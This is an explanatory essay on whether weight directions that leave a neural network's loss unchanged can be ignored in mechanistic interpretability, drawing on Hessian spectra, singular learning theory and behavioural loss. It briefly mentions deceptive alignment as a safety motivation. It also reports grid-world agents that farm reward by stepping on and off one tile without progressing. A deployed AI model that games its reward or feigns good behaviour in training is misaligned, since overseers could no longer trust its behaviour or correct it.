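# Whether weight directions that leave the loss unchanged can be ignored when explaining a neural network

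## Weights, loss and flat directions

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A language model's input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next.

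An optimiser starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures error. For a language model, the loss on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. This is about 0.7 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss over many examples. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, distinguish the training loss, an average over the finite set of examples used, from the population loss, an average over the whole distribution they came from. Because both are averages, each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it appears.

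People design a neural network's training procedure, but they don't write the function it learns. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that function in terms a person can follow, by studying the network's weights and activations. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The explanation is often a circuit, which *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes as a set of components, the variables they compute, and the interventions that confirm which component computes which variable. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to failures such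 as deceptive alignment, where a network behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal. To help with such failures, an explanation must also hold on inputs that nobody has tested.

It is awkward to explain a neural network by starting from its weights, because very different weight settings can amount to the same network. Degeneracy is the existence of many weight settings that are equivalent by some stated measure, such as equal loss or equal outputs on a named set of inputs. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue that degeneracy is a central obstacle to reverse engineering because weights that play no part in the computation obscure those that do.

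### Directions and curvature

A network with N weights corresponds to a point in N-dimensional space. A weight direction is a vector in that space, a way of changing the weights in fixed proportions. Moving along one direction might increase a single weight and leave the rest unchanged. Moving along another might change every weight, adding two units to the first for every unit it subtracts from the second.

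Two weights are enough to show the idea. Take a network with two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose that the correct answer is always 0, that the loss is the squared error, and that in every training example x₁ is 1 or −1 and x₂ is 0. The average training loss is then

L = w₁².

Plotted against the two weights, this loss forms a straight trough whose floor is the line w₁ = 0. Moving w₁ away from 0 raises the loss, while changing w₂ by any amount leaves it the same. The direction (0, 1) is therefore a loss-flat direction, meaning that the average training loss does not change along it, or changes by less than a stated tolerance.

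Curvature measures how fast the loss rises, to second order, along a direction. The Hessian collects this information for all directions at once. It is the square table of second derivatives, with the entry in row i and column j recording how the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. At a minimum of the loss the first-order slope is zero, and a step of length t along a unit direction v raises the loss by approximately

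½ t² vᵀHv.

For L = w₁², the Hessian has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Starting from w₁ = 0, a step of length t along w₁ raises the loss by t², a step along w₂ leaves it unchanged, and a step of length t that changes both weights equally raises it by t²/2. The Hessian's eigenvectors best separate steep directions from shallow ones, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector.

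The loss can change along a direction with zero curvature. The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ has the same Hessian at the origin as w₁², but moving w₂ away from the origin still raises it, by 0.0001 for a step of 0.1 and by 1 for a step of 1. Moving along two flat directions at once can also change the loss. If the loss is w₁²w₂², moving either weight alone from the origin leaves the loss at zero, but moving both raises it. The loss is zero only on the two axes, even though every entry of the Hessian at the origin is zero.

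The Hessian of a real network is too large to write out. For 150 million weights, it would have more than 2 × 10¹⁶ entries. Researchers instead multiply it by chosen vectors and infer the spread of eigenvalues from the results. Each multiplication takes little more computation than evaluating the gradient twice, at slightly shifted weights. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) did this for open models of up to about 100 billion weights. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed view of the low end of the spectrum, using language models trained with 150 million weights and resolving their eigenvalues over six orders of magnitude. In many of the runs, the spectrum had a group of large eigenvalues and then a long power-law tail. In the Hessian's tail, the i-th eigenvalue fell roughly as i to the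 power −0.65, so the curvature was between four and five times lower ten times further down the list.

Over the resolved range, the curvature decreases gradually, with no gap in the tail between the directions that matter and the flat ones. Exactly flat directions may exist below that range, but in practice "flat" has to mean flat to within a chosen tolerance ε.

Both teams also found negative eigenvalues, which mark directions along which the loss curves downwards. Granziol and Juarev estimated negative eigenvalues of very large magnitude for a 120-billion-weight OpenAI model, measured on text from Wikipedia. A trained network need not sit at a minimum of the loss, so the trough is an idealisation.

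### Symmetries that hold for every input

Some degeneracy follows from the network's design alone. The standard example is the attention head, a component of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each position in the text, and attention heads copy information from one position to another. For each position i, a head computes a set of mixing proportions Aᵢⱼ that fix how much it takes from each position j. It multiplies the vector xⱼ at each of those positions by a value matrix W_V, which turns it into a shorter vector. It then mixes the short vectors in the proportions Aᵢⱼ and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, which restores the original length. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these steps collapse into one:

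output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ.

The head's output depends on W_V and W_O only through their product, W_O W_V. Doubling every entry of W_V and halving every entry of W_O leaves that output unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix S of the right size, replacing W_V by S W_V and W_O by W_O S⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, because S⁻¹S cancels. If the head is 64 numbers wide and the network's vectors have 1,024 entries, the two matrices hold 131,072 weights, and the choice of S gives 64² = 4,096 independent ways to change them without affecting any output. Because a single entry of W_V therefore has no meaning on its own, researchers usually study the product instead.

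Strictly, these symmetries trace curves through weight space, whereas a weight direction is a straight line. In a head reduced to two weights, both starting at 1, the weights must follow the curve (c, 1/c) to keep their product at 1. The tangent to this curve at the starting point has the direction (1, −1), and a step of size t along it gives a product of (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t². If 1 is the best value for the product and the loss is quadratic around it, the loss rises only as t⁴. The loss therefore has zero curvature along the tangent at the starting point, but a long enough step still increases it substantially.

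The query and key matrices, which determine the mixing proportions, have the same freedom in plain attention. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, show that a change of basis between them leaves every prediction unchanged for every input. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their place in the text, gives the query–key pair a different symmetry group, which *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) treats separately from the standard one. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. According to *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026), each group then has one free change of basis for its values, rather than one per head as in ordinary attention.

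*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues symmetries in other components too. The common ReLU activation function passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also preserves the function. But a swap moves the network to a separate point in weight space, with no path of equivalent networks in between, so it creates duplicates rather than flat directions.

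### Degeneracies that depend on the data

In the two-weight network, w₂ was free because x₂ happened to be 0 in every training example, not because the design made it redundant. On an input with x₂ = 1, w₂ is added directly to the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a general form of this. Suppose that on every training input the activations fⱼ of some layer satisfy a fixed linear relation,

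Σⱼ cⱼ fⱼ(x) = 0.

Each neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of those activations. Adding any multiple of the numbers cⱼ to its incoming weights adds zero to that sum, so nothing downstream changes. The relation therefore gives one free direction for each neuron in the next layer. In the simplest case, two neurons have equal activations on every training input, so shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the network's output on that data. On an input where the two activations differ, the shifted weights give a different result.

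Zhao and colleagues classify symmetries by what they preserve and over which inputs. The strictest kind preserves the network's output on all possible inputs. Weaker kinds preserve it only on a particular batch of data, or preserve only an average over a distribution. Any symmetry of the strictest kind also satisfies the weaker definitions, but not vice versa. They note that two networks that match on average over one distribution are not guaranteed to perform alike on another.

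The degeneracies that vary from network to network are also the more informative ones. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, calls the generic symmetries "boring" because anyone can identify them from the architecture, and they exist whatever the network has learned. Different solutions have further degeneracies of their own, which reflect how each one models the data.

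Singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that Murfet works on, measures degeneracy with the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC is based on the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. In the simplest cases this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, and the exponent λ is the LLC. A lower λ means more degeneracy. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For w₁² alone, within a bounded patch of the plane, it is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. Whenever the loss is a plain sum of squares, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss. In Murfet's example, with ten weights and eight squares, it is 4. The rule fails for other shapes, such as Lau and colleagues' example w₁²w₂⁴, where λ is only ¼ although the loss depends on both weights. Researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weight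 settings around the trained one and averaging how far the loss rises, and they have done so for language models of up to 6.9 billion weights. Exact values to check the estimates against exist for few networks. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) used deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers, with up to about 100 million weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues want to represent a network in a form without its free directions, and then explain what remains. This is clearly safe for the change of basis inside an attention head, because the outputs stay the same on every possible input. Changing the weight w₂ in the small network also leaves the training loss exactly the same, but it leaves the outputs the same only when x₂ is 0, and w₂ alone determines how the network responds when x₂ is not 0. This raises the question of whether a direction plays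 no part in the mechanism just because the loss doesn't change along it.

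## The argument for discarding flat directions

Bushnaq and colleagues developed the case for discarding flat directions at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their 2024 paper, together with the summary that Apollo Research published alongside it, contains an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training selects a network's internal structure through the loss.
2. If a combination of weights can take any value without changing the loss, training did not select its value.
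3. These arbitrary values still appear in the weights and activations that a researcher inspects, and they obscure the structure that training did select.
4. A description that stays the same when the free combinations change is therefore a better starting point for reverse engineering than the raw weights.

Premise 1 roughly describes how training works. The random starting weights contain no information about the data, so the network can learn about the data only through the loss. The Apollo summary states that the learned features "must be determined by the loss landscape", which is the loss as a function of all the weights.

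Premise 2 is easiest to see when a direction is flat everywhere. If the loss is w₁², the slope along w₂ is zero at every point, so plain gradient descent, which only moves weights down the slope, never changes w₂. If w₂ is randomly initialised to 0.73, it is still 0.73 when training ends, and the task does not explain that value. Flatness at the end of training is weaker evidence, because the loss may have been steep along the same direction earlier, and the optimiser may have moved the weights a long way along it before the slope levelled out.

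Premise 3 has the least direct support. Researchers often find neurons that respond to many unrelated inputs, and circuits with no clear boundary. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that degeneracy is a central cause. They support this with a proof that removing some kinds of degeneracy leaves fewer interactions between a network's parts. Researchers already study the product W_O W_V in attention heads, and the proposal is to extend this practice to the degeneracies that a network acquires during training.

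### From dependent activations to free weights

The main example of an acquired degeneracy is a linear relation among a layer's activations, which frees one weight direction for each neuron in the next layer. Gradients give the same result in a form that also covers other degeneracies. If pᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ fⱼ is the weighted sum that neuron i receives, the weight Wᵢⱼ can affect the network's output y only through pᵢ, so by the chain rule

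∂y/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂pᵢ) fⱼ.

The gradient for each weight is thus the product of the activation that the weight multiplies and the sensitivity of the output to the receiving neuron. This sensitivity is an entry in the Jacobian, the table of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the intermediate values.

Now suppose that Σⱼ cⱼ fⱼ(x) = 0 on every training input. If the incoming weights of neuron i change in proportion to the numbers cⱼ, the output changes at the rate

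Σⱼ cⱼ ∂y/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂pᵢ) Σⱼ cⱼ fⱼ = 0.

If only r of a layer's d activations are linearly independent and the next layer has m neurons, the weights between the two layers have (d − r)m free directions.

Suppose two neurons each receive three activations that satisfy f₃ = f₁ + f₂ on every training input. Since f₁ + f₂ − f₃ = 0, adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to either neuron's weights changes nothing on the training data. The table shows three versions of the 2 × 3 weight matrix, with one table column per neuron, and the sums they produce when the activations are (1, 2, 3).

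| Version | Weights of neuron 1 | Weights of neuron 2 | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 2) | (0, −1, 4) | 7 and 10 |
| f₃ disconnected | (3, 2, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | 7 and 10 |
| f₁ disconnected | (0, −1, 3) | (0, −1, 4) | 7 and 10 |

The Hessian gives the same count. Suppose that these two sums are the network's outputs and that the training set has two inputs, with activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If one neuron's weights change by (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃), the average squared change in its output is ½[(δ₁ + δ₃)² + (δ₂ + δ₃)²]. The curvatures along the three eigenvectors are 3, 1 and 0, and the eigenvector with zero curvature is (1, 1, −1). The two neurons together have six independent weight directions, two of which leave the outputs on the training set unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues call the number of remaining directions, here four, the effective parameter count. They define it as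 twice the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss, which measures how far a changed network's outputs depart from the original's.

Dependence in the Jacobian has a similar effect. If the network's final output is p₁ + p₂, then adding an amount to a weight of neuron 1 and subtracting the same amount from the matching weight of neuron 2 doesn't change the output. That gives three free directions, one for each activation. One combination of them was already free because of the relation among the activations, so the total is four free directions out of six, not five. In deeper networks, free directions that come from the Jacobian may be flat only to second order.

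The third source of flat directions that Bushnaq and colleagues identify is a group of ReLU neurons that switch on and off together on every training input. Whenever the neurons are on, they pass their inputs through unchanged, so the weight matrices before and after them act as a single product. One matrix can then undo a change of basis made in the other, as long as the change doesn't alter when the neurons switch on. Two attention heads that always mix positions in the same proportions allow similar changes. If each head is 64 numbers wide, the pair has 8,192 flat directions on top of those that every head has.

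Real activations never satisfy a linear relation exactly, so the count needs a tolerance. Suppose a combination of activations has a typical size of 0.05 on the training data instead of zero. Changing the weight on it by δ raises a squared-error loss by roughly (0.05δ)². If the tolerance allows the loss to rise by ε = 0.01, the weight can change by up to 2. The proposed rule treats a combination as free when its typical size is below √ε, which is 0.1 here.

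The number of effective parameters can depend on the tolerance ε, even for a single weight. If the loss is 0.01w² + w⁴, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. The weight counts as one effective parameter when ε is far below 0.0002, and as half of one when ε is far above it. Bushnaq and colleagues don't fix a value for ε but suggest choosing it to suit the question, for instance by using the variation between networks trained on the same task from different random starts.

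### Rewriting the network

In the second row of the table, f₃ no longer interacts with the next layer, and four weights give the same result as six. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that whenever the relation is exact, they can disconnect one activation from the next layer without changing anything on the training data. They address the worry that the relation might fail on new inputs by arguing that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, should shrink the weights concerned.

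But the third row disconnects f₁ instead and fits just as well. Setting weights to zero therefore simplifies the network without giving a unique description, and the argument's conclusion requires a description that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices. The interaction basis attempts to provide one by describing each layer with combinations of activations instead of individual neurons. To find it, one drops the combinations that are zero throughout the training data and rescales the rest to a common size. One then rotates them to line up with the combinations that affect the output most, and drops any that have no effect. Apart from signs and ties, the result is the same however one linearly recombines the layer's activations beforehand.

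Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) found in *The Local Interaction Basis* that a version of this basis helped isolate the relevant features of toy networks trained on modular addition and image classification, but did not make two language models easier to understand. The failure on language models doesn't refute premise 3, because the method also assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and language models may well have more.

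### Degeneracy and generalisation

Bushnaq and colleagues expect good networks to contain a lot of degeneracy, because singular learning theory links degeneracy to generalisation (low error on new examples from the same distribution). The theory treats learning as Bayesian updating, which starts with a probability for every weight setting and, after n examples, multiplies each probability by e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n end up with almost no probability. The total probability around a solution therefore depends on the volume of settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. This volume shrinks as n^(−λ), where λ is the solution's learning coefficient. If two solutions have the same loss but learning coefficients of 4 and 5, the one with 4 is more degenerate and becomes about n times as probable as the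 other, ignoring constants.

An older version of the claim, which *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) traces to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, uses curvature instead of λ. Some of the evidence for it comes from grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted the training set. According to *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026), relative flatness consistently predicted generalisation in grokking experiments, and networks steered away from flat solutions generalised much later.

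Raw curvature has a known defect, though, which is that it can differ between weight settings that compute the same function. Suppose a network computes w₂·ReLU(w₁x) and is trained on the single example x = 1 with the correct answer 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give exactly the same function, but the largest curvature of the squared error is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. A solution can therefore be sharp, meaning that it has high curvature, and still generalise well. The learning coefficient doesn't have this defect, since it is ½ at both settings.

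Flat solutions can also generalise badly. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) proves this for small networks with one input. It notes that rescaling can't explain the result, because it can make a solution arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. With logistic loss, the whole landscape flattens as the training loss approaches zero. If a network gives the correct one of two answers a probability p, the curvature with respect to its score is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Low curvature can therefore mean that a computation already gives the correct answer with high confidence, which is a problem for premise 2 as well. But in the paper's experiments, gradient descent did not reach the badly generalising solutions, especially when there were many examples. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025)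 adds that explanations of generalisation based on flatness are incomplete because they leave out the size of the dataset.

Joar Skalse's more basic objection, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), is that degeneracy has no necessary connection with simplicity. Skalse's example is a learner with 15 weights that fits fourth-degree polynomials. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two weights, and so on up to the constant term, which is a product of five. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit the single data point (1, 1), and the constant seems the more sensible guess.

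But a product is zero whenever one of its factors is, so a longer product can be made zero in more ways. To express x⁴, the learner must set the other four coefficients to zero, and there are 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 ways to do so by setting one factor in each to zero. For the constant, there are only 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. More weight settings therefore lie close to x⁴, and the learner is biased towards the more complex function.

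When the data determine the whole function, the learning coefficient λ is 5/2 in both cases, not lower for x⁴ as Skalse states. The extra volume around x⁴ comes from a logarithmic factor. The coefficients do differ for a learner with two weights and the function ax⁴ + b³. There, λ is 2/3 when the correct function is x⁴, because the loss rises only as b⁶ as b moves away from zero, compared with 1 when the correct function is the constant 1. The more complex function is more degenerate in this example only because of how the weights encode it.

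Skalse concludes that generalisation depends on the prior over weights and on the map from weights to functions, and that singular learning theory leaves both out. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* replies that the learning coefficient depends on the prior, the map and the data distribution together. The polynomial result comes from an unusual map, so the theory can hardly be leaving the map out. Foré also cites a theorem by Sumio Watanabe, who founded the theory, that a Bayesian learner's expected error approaches λ/n for large n. A gap remains because practitioners train networks by gradient descent on finite data.

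Daniel Murfet, replying under Skalse's post, separated two questions. The first is how a model with more weights than data points can generalise at all, which Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks generalise well on natural data. Murfet thinks the theory reduces this to the question of why their learning coefficients, along with a second quantity called the singular fluctuation, are low on such data, and that nobody has answered that question. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism, and added that low learning coefficients almost certainly do go with simplicity in neural networks. Degeneracy is therefore plausibly linked to generalisation in neural networks, but the theory does not prove the link.

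Murfet and Skalse were both discussing error on the training distribution. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derived a bound that also covers other inputs. If some weight setting w* predicts well, a Bayesian learner's total error over N predictions is at most the total error of w*, plus Nε, plus a description length C. C is the number of times one would have to halve the space of weight settings to reach the share that matches w* to within ε. The match must hold on every possible input, whereas the learning coefficient uses an average over the training distribution. A direction that leaves the loss unchanged only because of a relation in the training data does not reduce C if that relation fails on other inputs.

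The argument for discarding flat directions does not depend on the link between degeneracy and generalisation. Even if degenerate networks generalised no better than others, any weight in a trained network that could vary without changing the loss could still do so, and premises 2 and 3 would be no stronger or weaker. The link does give a reason to expect many such weights in the networks people want to explain.

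### How many directions a network needs

If this expectation is right, making a network larger than its task requires should mostly add flat directions. Matveev, Esser and colleagues, including Bushnaq, tested this in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) with a measure they call the behavioural recovery rank.

They start with a trained network and a probe set, a finite set of inputs on which to compare outputs. They compute the Hessian of the behavioural loss on the probe set and order its eigenvectors by curvature, so that the first is the direction along which a small step changes the outputs most. Then they take the displacement from a reference point to the trained weights θ*, and keep only its components along the first k eigenvectors:

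θ̂ₖ = θ_ref + Πₖ(θ* − θ_ref).

Πₖ is the projection onto those k directions, and the reference point θ_ref is either zero or the weights before training. The recovery rank is the smallest k for which the reconstructed network performs well enough. The threshold for "well enough" can be a fixed error or a fraction of the improvement from the reference point to the trained network.

For the six weights in the table, with zero as the reference point, the curvatures are 3, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Keeping only the first four directions changes neuron 2's weights from (0, −1, 4) to (5/3, 2/3, 7/3), which still give 10 when the activations are (1, 2, 3). The recovery rank is therefore at most four, however strict the standard.

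In the main experiment, "student" networks with between 3 and 20 hidden neurons were trained to copy the outputs of a randomly generated "teacher" network with ten hidden neurons. The teacher's width determined the difficulty of the task. Each neuron added to a student added 21 weights, including its bias. The recovery rank grew by 10.8 directions per added neuron while students were narrower than the teacher, and by 1.7 once they were at least as wide. Matveev and colleagues had set the breakpoint at ten neurons in advance, and estimating it from the data gave 9.5. Beyond that point, more than nine tenths of the added weights contributed no new direction that the task needed at those tolerances.

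This is good evidence that spare capacity becomes degeneracy, at least when the tolerance is fairly loose. At stricter tolerances, the rank kept growing with width because many directions with small but nonzero curvature began to matter.

The rank also did not level off on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Networks with 26,506 to 152,970 weights all reached 95 to 97 per cent accuracy, but the larger ones needed more directions to recover a given accuracy, roughly in proportion to their size. Matveev and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that width was still adding relevant directions. They trained only one network of each size and set no accuracy target above 92 per cent, which is about what a linear classifier achieves. Still, the largest network needed fewer than a tenth as many directions as it had weights.

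The team compared the recovery rank with pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting parts of it. Each pruning method removed either the smallest weights, the weights with the least estimated effect on the outputs, or whole neurons one at a time. In the teacher–student experiment, the number of weights that each method had to keep continued to grow after the students became wider than the teacher. The team also tried ordering the directions by how much each contributed to the reconstruction, rather than by curvature alone. This roughly halved the recovery rank, which was then lower than the number of weights kept by every pruning method at every width.

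The table shows how pruning can miss redundancy. Activation f₃ is entirely redundant on the training data, but deleting its weights from the original matrix changes neuron 1's sum from 7 to 1. The deletion is harmless only if the weights on f₁ and f₂ change to compensate. Matveev and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. When they refitted the output layer after each deletion, the number of weights left after removing neurons stopped growing with the student's width, but it still grew for the two methods that delete individual weights. Part of the gap therefore arose because the remaining weights had not been adjusted, and the rest suggests the redundancy lies in combinations spread across many weights and neurons.

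The recovery rank is too weak a basis for explanation to support the argument. Rescaling the weights on either side of a ReLU neuron leaves the function unchanged but alters the Hessian's eigenvectors, so two weight settings for the same function can have different recovery ranks. A low rank also does not give a short description. Each eigenvector has an entry for every weight in the network, so writing down 100 of them takes 100 times as many numbers as writing down the weights.

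## Same loss or same outputs

An explanation of a network has to account for its outputs, but the argument for discarding flat directions is based on the loss. The loss reduces all the outputs to one average, so two networks with the same loss can give different outputs.

Take a network with a single weight t and two training inputs. It outputs cos t on the first input and sin t on the second, and the correct answer to both is 0. If the loss is half the average squared error, then

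L(t) = ¼(cos² t + sin² t) = ¼

for every t, so the weight can take any value without affecting the loss. At t = 0 the two outputs are (1, 0), and at t ≈ 0.93 they are (0.6, 0.8). Both answers have changed, with a smaller error on the first input paying for a larger one on the second. Premise 2 of the argument is true here, since training did not select the value of t. Yet t is the only thing that determines what this network does.

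The behavioural loss registers the change. It compares a network with weights θ to the original network with weights θ*, and ignores the correct answers:

L_B(θ) = (1/2n) Σₓ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

The sum runs over the n inputs of a probe set, and f_θ(x) is the list of outputs on input x. The behavioural loss between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is ¼(0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.20, while the training loss is 0.25 at both points. The factor of ½ follows Matveev and colleagues. Bushnaq and colleagues, who introduced the measure, leave it out, so their values are twice as large.

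Bushnaq and colleagues give three reasons for the change of measure. First, unless a network has the lowest possible loss, other networks can match its loss while computing different functions. Second, the learning coefficient is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and people often want to explain networks that stopped training before they reached one. Third, two functions that differ only by noise should count as the same, but the learning coefficient describes the limit in which the tolerance ε goes to zero. Comparing outputs deals with the first two problems, but the third needs a nonzero tolerance.

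### Equal loss in trained networks

The one-weight network is contrived, but the same thing happens in large trained networks. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) tested an image classifier with 22 million weights. They changed its weights in small steps, steering towards very different activations while holding either the outputs or the loss approximately fixed on 512 labelled photographs. In some runs they held all the logits fixed, the 1,000 scores per image from which the classifier computes its probabilities. In others they held fixed the loss on each image, or only the average loss.

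The table gives the share of the 512 images that kept their original top prediction. The team measured the change in activations on a scale from 0 (the same geometry) to 1 (no similarity).

| Held fixed | Numbers held fixed | Predictions kept, activations changed by 0.2 | Predictions kept, activations changed by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logits | 512,000 | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Loss on each image | 512 | 91.6% | 87.5% |
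| Average loss | 1 | 83.1% | 79.3% |

With only the average loss fixed, about a fifth of the predictions changed. Fixing the loss on each image reduced the changes less than one might expect, because that loss depends only on the probability of the correct category. If that probability is 0.3, the network still predicts the correct category when the other 0.7 is spread thinly over many categories, but predicts a wrong one when the 0.7 is concentrated there. The team deliberately looked for unusual networks, so these figures show how much predictions can change at equal loss. A random step of the same size might change far fewer.

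A single reward number can constrain behaviour just as loosely. Huang and colleagues trained ten agents to go round a track in a small grid world, giving them 3 points for each arrow tile they entered clockwise. They searched nearby weights for agents that acted differently but earned about as many points. The three agents that ended up furthest from the originals stepped on and off a single tile, collecting points without progressing round the track.

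Engineers who compress language models face this problem in practice, because they want the smaller model to replace the original without users noticing. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) therefore separates measures of capability, such as accuracy, from measures of distance from the original model. One distance measure is the share of answers that flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If five answers in a hundred flip each way, accuracy is unchanged and the flip rate is 10 per cent. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It correlated well with flips in the paper's tests, but the relation between the two varies with the text. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) attributes the number of changed decisions to how many of the original model's choices were nearly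 tied.

### The curvature of the behavioural loss

Let J(x) be the derivative of the outputs on input x with respect to the weights, a table with one row for each output and one column for each weight. A small step δ away from θ* changes the outputs on x by approximately J(x)δ. Substituting this into the behavioural loss gives

L_B(θ* + δ) ≈ (1/2n) Σₓ ‖J(x)δ‖² = ½ δᵀHδ, where H = (1/n) Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x).

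The Hessian of the behavioural loss at θ* is therefore the average of JᵀJ over the probe set. Its curvature along a unit direction v is

vᵀHv = (1/n) Σₓ ‖J(x)v‖².

The curvature is an average of squares, so changes on different inputs cannot cancel. It is zero along a direction v exactly when J(x)v = 0 for every input x in the probe set, which means that moving along v preserves every output to first order. In the one-weight network, J is −sin t on the first input and cos t on the second, so the curvature is ½(sin² t + cos² t) = ½ at every t.

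Like the loss, the outputs can still change at higher order along a direction with zero curvature.

The Hessian of the training loss contains the same matrix and a second term. For squared error and a network with one output, the decomposition that Matveev and colleagues use becomes

H_train = (1/n) Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x) + (1/n) Σₓ (f(x) − y(x)) ∇²f(x),

where y(x) is the correct answer and ∇²f(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The second term weights the curvature of each output by the error that remains on it. In the one-weight network the errors are cos t and sin t and the second derivatives are −cos t and −sin t, so this term is −½. It exactly cancels the +½ from the first term, which is how the loss stays flat while the outputs move. If a network fits every training answer exactly, the errors are zero and the two Hessians are equal. Otherwise the second term can be positive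 or negative along a given direction, and where it is negative enough the training loss curves downwards.

Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, consider a smooth curve of weight settings that all make the same predictions. Any loss that depends only on the predictions is constant along the curve, so its slope along the curve's tangent is zero. Directions that preserve the outputs are therefore flat to first order, but they add that the converse need not hold. They count predictions as the same only if they match on every input, or on all but a negligible share of the input distribution, which is stricter than matching on a training set.

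Their theorem says nothing about curvature, and the loss can in fact curve along such a tangent. In the attention head reduced to two weights, a step t from (1, 1) along (1, −1) gives a product of p = 1 − t². Suppose that training stopped early and the best product is 2, with a loss of (p − 2)². The loss after the step is

(−1 − t²)² = 1 + 2t² + t⁴.

The training loss has positive curvature in this direction, even though the direction is tangent to a curve of networks that give identical outputs on every input. The behavioural loss along the same step is ½(p − 1)² = ½t⁴, which has zero curvature at t = 0. When a network is not at a minimum, the Hessian of the training loss can therefore show curvature along a symmetry of the architecture, and it can also be flat in directions that change the outputs.

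### When equal loss guarantees equal outputs

Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, had already studied sets of weight settings with identical outputs on the training data, calling them "behaviour manifolds". Suppose a network has N weights, k training inputs and one output. Keeping the output on one input unchanged imposes one equation on the weights, so the networks that match on all k inputs usually form a set with at least N − k dimensions. The set can have more dimensions if the equations are not independent, for instance because an early layer gives two inputs the same activations.

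A reader asked whether behaviour could change while the loss stayed constant. Hebbar replied that it could at a local minimum, though probably very rarely, but not at a zero-loss minimum of a regression task, because only one list of outputs has zero error. The claim about regression is right, but the claim about rarity applies only to minima. Where the loss still has a slope, fixing its value imposes a single equation on the weights and leaves a set with N − 1 dimensions, however many outputs the network has. The image classifier with only its average loss fixed was at such a point.

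A language model cannot reach zero loss, since the same text can continue in several ways. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, splits the average loss of a model with weights w into two parts:

L(w) = S + D(q‖p_w).

S is the entropy of the true distribution q, which no model can remove, and D is the KL divergence from q to the model's distribution p_w. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If two outcomes are equally likely, the lowest possible loss is about 0.69, and a model reaches it only by predicting one half for each. All weight settings whose loss equals the entropy therefore make the same predictions, at least on inputs that the data distribution produces. Either measure gives the same answer for a model that fits the true distribution perfectly.

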